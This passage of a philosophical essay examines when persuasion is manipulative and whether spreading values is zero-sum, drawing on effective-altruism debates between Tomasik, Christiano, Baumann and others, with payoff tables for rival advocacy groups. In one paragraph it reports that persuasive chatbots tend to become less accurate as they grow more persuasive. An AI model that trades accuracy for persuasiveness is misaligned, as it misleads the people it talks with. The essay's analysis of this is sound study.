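|---|---|---|
| Jones quotes Scripture as if he believed it | Probably not | Yes |
| The neighbour argues openly from a faith he doesn't share | Yes, if the argument is good | Yes |
| Green plays down her main aim | Probably not | Yes |
| Ruth leaves out the piglets | Probably not | Yes |
| Daphne misleads Charles about the shop | No | Yes |
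| Ruth threatens to sulk | Yes | No |
| James argues Jacques out of his faith | Possibly | Doubtful |
| Peter bombards Claire with arguments | Yes | Only if the question is whether he manipulates her |

The test works well when the speaker is hiding something but badly when the speaker is applying pressure. Ruth's threat to sulk passes because it works only if her father knows what she wants. Peter's arguments also pass, since Claire already knows what he wants. They may not be manipulative, but passing the test doesn't make them permissible.

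Jacques might have accepted the arguments against God even if James had told him about the inheritance, since his cousin's greed does not make them any weaker. If so, the test implies that James did not manipulate him. Someone who agrees with Gorin would count this as a failure of the test, while someone who thinks James was wicked but not manipulative would accept the result. Even if the result is correct, it does not justify what James did.

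Innocent people can also fail the test. Suppose a woman publishes a sound argument under a man's name because many of her readers would dismiss it if they knew who had written it. Her persuasion depends on concealment, but the readers' prejudice is at fault. She passes if we ask instead whether the hidden fact gives the listener a good reason to reconsider. Her sex doesn't, because it has no bearing on her argument, but Jones's disbelief does matter to people who are voting for him as a fellow believer. This version works better, but people who disagree about what is relevant will also disagree about who passes.

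Advocates need a different adjustment. A barrister who obeys the rules of evidence isn't manipulating the jury, even though the jury might change its verdict if it learned everything the rules had excluded. Jurors only need to know that the rules exclude some evidence, not what that evidence is.

There is little evidence about how much persuasion would survive full disclosure. When Costello and colleagues warned people about their chatbot, its effect wasn't detectably weaker, but the warning disclosed only the chatbot's aim. People might have been harder to convince if they had also known that chatbots tend to become less accurate as they become more persuasive, or if they had heard the best evidence on the other side.

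## Whether changing other people's values is a contest or a help

Even when a speaker hides nothing from the listener, persuasion may work against someone else's aims. If Anna openly convinces half her town that animal suffering matters, Ben, who disagrees, will have fewer allies when the town next votes on pig farming. He may campaign to win them back, and if his campaign is as effective as hers, opinion will end up where it began despite a lot of work on both sides.

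In 2013 two writers connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, disagreed about whether to enter such contests. Brian Tomasik argued that spreading one's values often does more good than working to prevent human extinction. Paul Christiano replied that changing society's values was probably not a reasonable goal.

### Tomasik's case for spreading values

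Tomasik published *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* on his website, Reducing Suffering, in April 2013. Many effective altruists prioritized preventing human extinction because people might one day settle other planets and create enormous amounts of whatever is good. Tomasik pointed out that those people might not want to create what a particular altruist thinks is good.

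His example is Bob, who wants future people to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people would find such a universe pointless, so Bob needs humanity to survive and also to share his aim. Let P be the probability that humans settle space, N the number of people competing to shape the future, and U the number of them who agree with Bob. If each person has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, and Bob sees almost no value in any other future, the value he can expect is proportional to:

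P × U/N

Raising either P or U by 1 percent raises the result by 1 percent, so Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that an organisation spending millions of dollars on extinction risk would be lucky to achieve a change of 0.1 percent, while one that promoted utilitronium might increase the number of supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent.

This advantage depends on the value being rare. If Bob has 5,000 allies, 50 converts increase their number by 1 percent, but if he has 50 million, even 50,000 converts increase it by only 0.1 percent.

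Bob might also see a little value in futures without utilitronium, which would give him more reason to work on survival. Suppose such a future is worth a ten-thousandth as much to him as one with it, and one person in 100,000 shares his aim. Work on survival then becomes 11 times as valuable as the simple formula implies. Tomasik thought spreading the value would still be the better choice, because with so few supporters it might be a thousand times easier to achieve a given percentage increase.

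Michael Dickens, another writer in the movement, agreed with such arguments in 2014, when he gave his whole donations budget to an animal charity. A year later he still saw no obvious flaw in the mathematics, but he gave the argument little weight because the numbers came from intuition.

Tomasik also considered what would happen if everyone reasoned like Bob and promoted their own values instead of working to prevent extinction. He replied that one person's choice would hardly affect what the others did. That is true of nearly everyone, but people who reason this way can all end up worse off.

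### Christiano's reply and Tomasik's retraction

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) discusses attempts to make people care more about animals, God, other people or their ancestors, in the hope that the change will last and eventually affect how society uses its resources. He first calls this far-fetched, but his main argument is that such a change would not be particularly desirable even if someone could bring it about.

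In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann, who studies ways of reducing future suffering, summarises the main reason not to spread our values. He writes that Christiano thinks value spreading is often a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. Christiano argues that if we spread our values, other groups will spread opposing ones and nothing will change overall, so we should abstain. Christiano has also estimated that convincing another 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 percent better through its effect on the values people hold in the far future.

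Tomasik resisted these arguments at first, but he later added a note to his essay saying that he now disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to "defect" in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting against the others, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone acts that way than if everyone cooperates.

Tomasik kept part of his original view. He says in the note that using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about is not antagonistic, and that people should welcome it. He says purely self-promotional value spreading wastes resources that could go to projects that benefit both sides. The note does not change his point about rare values, but the formula ignored how other groups would respond.

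### A contest between two groups

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups who disagree about wild nature. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering they contain. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats.

Suppose ecologists and welfarists each have 100 units of money and time. The ecologists use theirs to run nature reserves, and the welfarists use theirs to treat sick animals. Each group then spends 30 units trying to convert the other. If the campaigns are equally effective, they cancel out, and each group has 70 units left for its own aims instead of the 100 it would have had under a truce.

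The groups may campaign anyway. Suppose that an unanswered campaign wins over people who control 50 of the other group's units:

| | Welfarists don't campaign | Welfarists campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists don't campaign | 100 each | Ecologists 50, welfarists 120 |
| Ecologists campaign | Ecologists 120, welfarists 50 | 70 each |

If the welfarists don't campaign, the ecologists get 120 units by campaigning and 100 by not campaigning. If the welfarists do campaign, the ecologists get 70 by campaigning and 50 by not campaigning. Each group does better by campaigning whatever the other does, so without an agreement both will probably campaign and end up with 70 units each.

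In 2008 Toby Ord, who later wrote about moral trade, suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates could cancel some of their opposing spending and give the money to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. Tomasik had heard of couples who both stay at home on election day because their votes would cancel out, but not of any organisation that arranged such deals between donors.

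He suggests several reasons for this. Each side may overestimate how well it campaigns, and the weaker side may not want to admit that each of its dollars achieves less. Some organisations do more than campaign, so a rival's spending does not cancel all their work. Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on, which a truce would not help them do.

### When the example fails

Real campaigns are seldom equally effective. Suppose the welfarists persuade better and gain a net 40 units from the ecologists through converts. They end up with 110 units and the ecologists with 30, so the welfarists would refuse a simple truce that left them with 100. But the campaigns still used up 60 units in total. If the ecologists offered 15 units in return for a truce, the welfarists would have 115 and the ecologists 85, and both would be better off than if they had campaigned.

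One side may also have far more supporters. In Slate Star Codex's dialogue *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), one speaker argues that effective altruists' political donations would not cancel out, because effective altruists tend to have similar backgrounds and moral assumptions, so most of their money would go to the same side.

The example also assumes that everyone already belongs to a group. Suppose undecided people have another 100 units, and each campaign wins half of them. Both groups then have 120 units, more than the truce would have given them. But if each had spent only 5, they would still have divided the undecided people equally, and each would have had 145. So undecided people give both groups a reason to campaign, but the groups may still spend too much.

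Baumann argues that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare, and that even pure promotion of one's own values benefits people overall unless the two sides' values are completely opposed. The example only partly supports this conclusion. Suppose each group thinks the other's projects are half as good as its own. A truce is then worth 150 to each (100 + 50) and a contest is worth 105 (70 + 35), so a contest still leaves both worse off. But neither group would now gain by starting one, because even an unanswered campaign would be worth only 145 (120 + 25).

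The example measures success by what people value now, but they might give up some of those values if they thought about them more. Suppose many ecologists have never thought about what starvation is like for a fawn, and would side with the welfarists if they did. The welfarists' arguments would draw members away from the ecologists' movement, but those members might not regard the change as a loss.

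Finally, the fawns have no units of their own. Dickens notes that chickens can't campaign for their values but have an interest in not being tortured, so spreading concern for animals can be a way of cooperating with them. A truce on discussing animal suffering may be good for both groups but bad for the animals.

### Persuasion that the listener can welcome

Correcting a mistaken belief is different because it can help someone by their own standards. Suppose an ecologist is about to spend 40 units protecting a rare beetle in a reserve, and a welfarist tells him the beetle no longer lives there. He can thank her and spend the money on another reserve, even though they still disagree about what nature is for.

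If she persuades him to care more about the suffering of individual animals than about the survival of species, he may also thank her, but he will be judging by his new values, and he will be spending his money badly by his old ones. Tomasik illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want to kill anyone and knows the pill would change that.

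Tomasik thinks some changes of value are unlike the pill. Many people are glad when evidence, philosophical argument or a clear thought experiment changes their minds, as students are in a good seminar, but they resent deceptive images, ominous music and smears. An activist who converts supporters of the death penalty with good arguments does more than move people from one camp to another, because the converts now hold a better-informed view.

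This is harder to apply to someone who doesn't want to change. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who thinks that African Americans should be slaves and regards any attempt to persuade him as underhanded. Tomasik says that even a purely intellectual argument would "technically" harm Joe, but adds that any realistic compromise would be almost entirely against slavery, because its opponents have far more power. That conclusion is right, but the reason is poor, because the same reasoning would favour slaveholders if they had the power. The people Joe would enslave have just as strong a claim to freedom whoever holds power, so persuading him is worthwhile even if it is a contest.

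Correcting a belief isn't always welcome either. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that people hold on to many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, yet take pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose a man would lose his friends if he accepted the evidence on climate change. A persuader who ignores this is insensitive, and one who tells him he holds his view only to fit in is insulting. One who quietly reassures him that people like him accept the evidence is, in Marshall's view, manipulating him.

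Marshall still favours persuasion and thinks other considerations can justify it. He also thinks a listener's fully informed consent can remove the disrespect. The ecologist would probably have agreed to hear about the beetle if asked, but the man with the sceptical friends might not have agreed to hear about the climate.

### Who is helping whom to reflect?

Tomasik's distinction between promoting values and helping people reflect is easy to abuse, because nearly every advocate expects the listener to agree after enough thought. The ecologist and the welfarist can both say, "I'm only helping you see what you really care about," but they can't both be right if they predict that the same listener will reach opposite conclusions.

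We have good reason to distrust such predictions. *Effective altruism in a non ideal world* notes that people often overestimate how far their views would prevail in an open debate. Dickens estimated that he had thought about his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9 percent of people. That left about 7 million who had thought about theirs as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. We also don't know that everyone would agree on reflection. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, people with very different worldviews all want health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement is weak evidence about their final values.

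It is more useful to look at what advocates do. Baumann separates the effects of advocacy into those that promote reflection, by giving people arguments on both sides, and those that merely promote the advocate's values. He thinks only the second kind is a problem for cooperation. One lecture can have both effects, but we can ask whether the lecturer presents the best opposing arguments and would accept the audience finding them stronger. We can also ask whether the same method would work equally well for the opposite conclusion. Ominous music, for example, can make viewers fear either wolves or the people who want to control wolves. A thought experiment can mislead too, but listeners can examine it and answer with one of their own.

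Even facts can be part of a contest. Suppose the welfarists publicise only how many fawns starve, and the ecologists publicise only failed attempts to help wildlife. Each group picks its facts to serve its cause, and someone who reads only one leaflet may be misled, as Ruth's father was when she left out the piglets. Reading both will leave them better informed, even if the two groups end up with the same number of supporters.

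Tomasik therefore thinks that opposing groups who improve the debate may have good reason to continue, even when their effects on public opinion cancel out. Groups who rely on underhanded methods would do better to stop. This distinction is reasonable, but the two groups might inform readers just as well by spending 10 units on a joint leaflet, including the facts embarrassing to each side, as by spending 60 on separate ones.

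### Later views on value spreading

In his 2017 survey of the arguments, Baumann was mildly optimistic about moral advocacy, his usual term for value spreading. He argued that a committed minority can achieve a lot. For example, most people care little about farm animals, but laws requiring slaughterhouses to stun animals still prevent a great deal of suffering. Advocates also don't need to predict the future in detail, because the people they convince can respond to whatever happens.

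This assumes that advocacy creates more supporters than opponents, that people with better values act better, and that human values will affect the future. Any of these assumptions could be false. Baumann mentions that the anti-gay campaigning of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation, may have created more gay rights activists. He also notes that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, which could hinder efforts to reduce wild animals' suffering.

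Dickens was more worried about the lack of evidence. He pointed out that animal charities have trouble showing that they reduce meat consumption, and that showing they change what people fundamentally care about is even harder. Hardly any of the experiments on meat and charity measured values, which supports his point. But he made an exception for good arguments, which he thought were generally worth spreading even if the person making them is wrong.

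According to 80,000 Hours' *Promoting positive values*, the philosopher William MacAskill has argued that slavery might have ended much later, or never, without the abolitionists, and that changes in values could persist for thousands of years. If he is right, advocacy can achieve more than Christiano supposed, but the losing side also has more at stake and so a stronger reason to fight back.

*Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (Anthis, 2018) responds to the charge that value spreading is uncooperative. Anthis wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, and reports never having heard anyone object, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" Anthis thinks few people are deeply attached to their indifference and many are happy to lose it. This may be true of people who have never thought about pigs, but a pig farmer has more at stake.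 Other people may also welcome the idea of caring about more animals until they learn what they would have to give up.

Christiano returned to the subject in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), an essay mainly about how people might work out what they want while AI systems compete on their behalf. He wrote that persuasion often doesn't fit neatly into either deliberation or competition. People need to hear each other's arguments to find out what they want, but those conversations also give them a motive to filter facts and play on each other's fears. They could agree not to manipulate each other, or think separately for a while, but he expected any solution to be messy.

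The programmer Wei Dai replied that almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation or enforce such agreements. He also doubted that people would reason well without competition. He suggested that good standards of argument had spread from the European Enlightenment largely because other societies were conquered or had to keep up. Christiano saw little evidence that people would permanently lose those standards if the competitive pressure stopped. Dai answered that nobody can observe the far future, but that he could already see the standards slipping.
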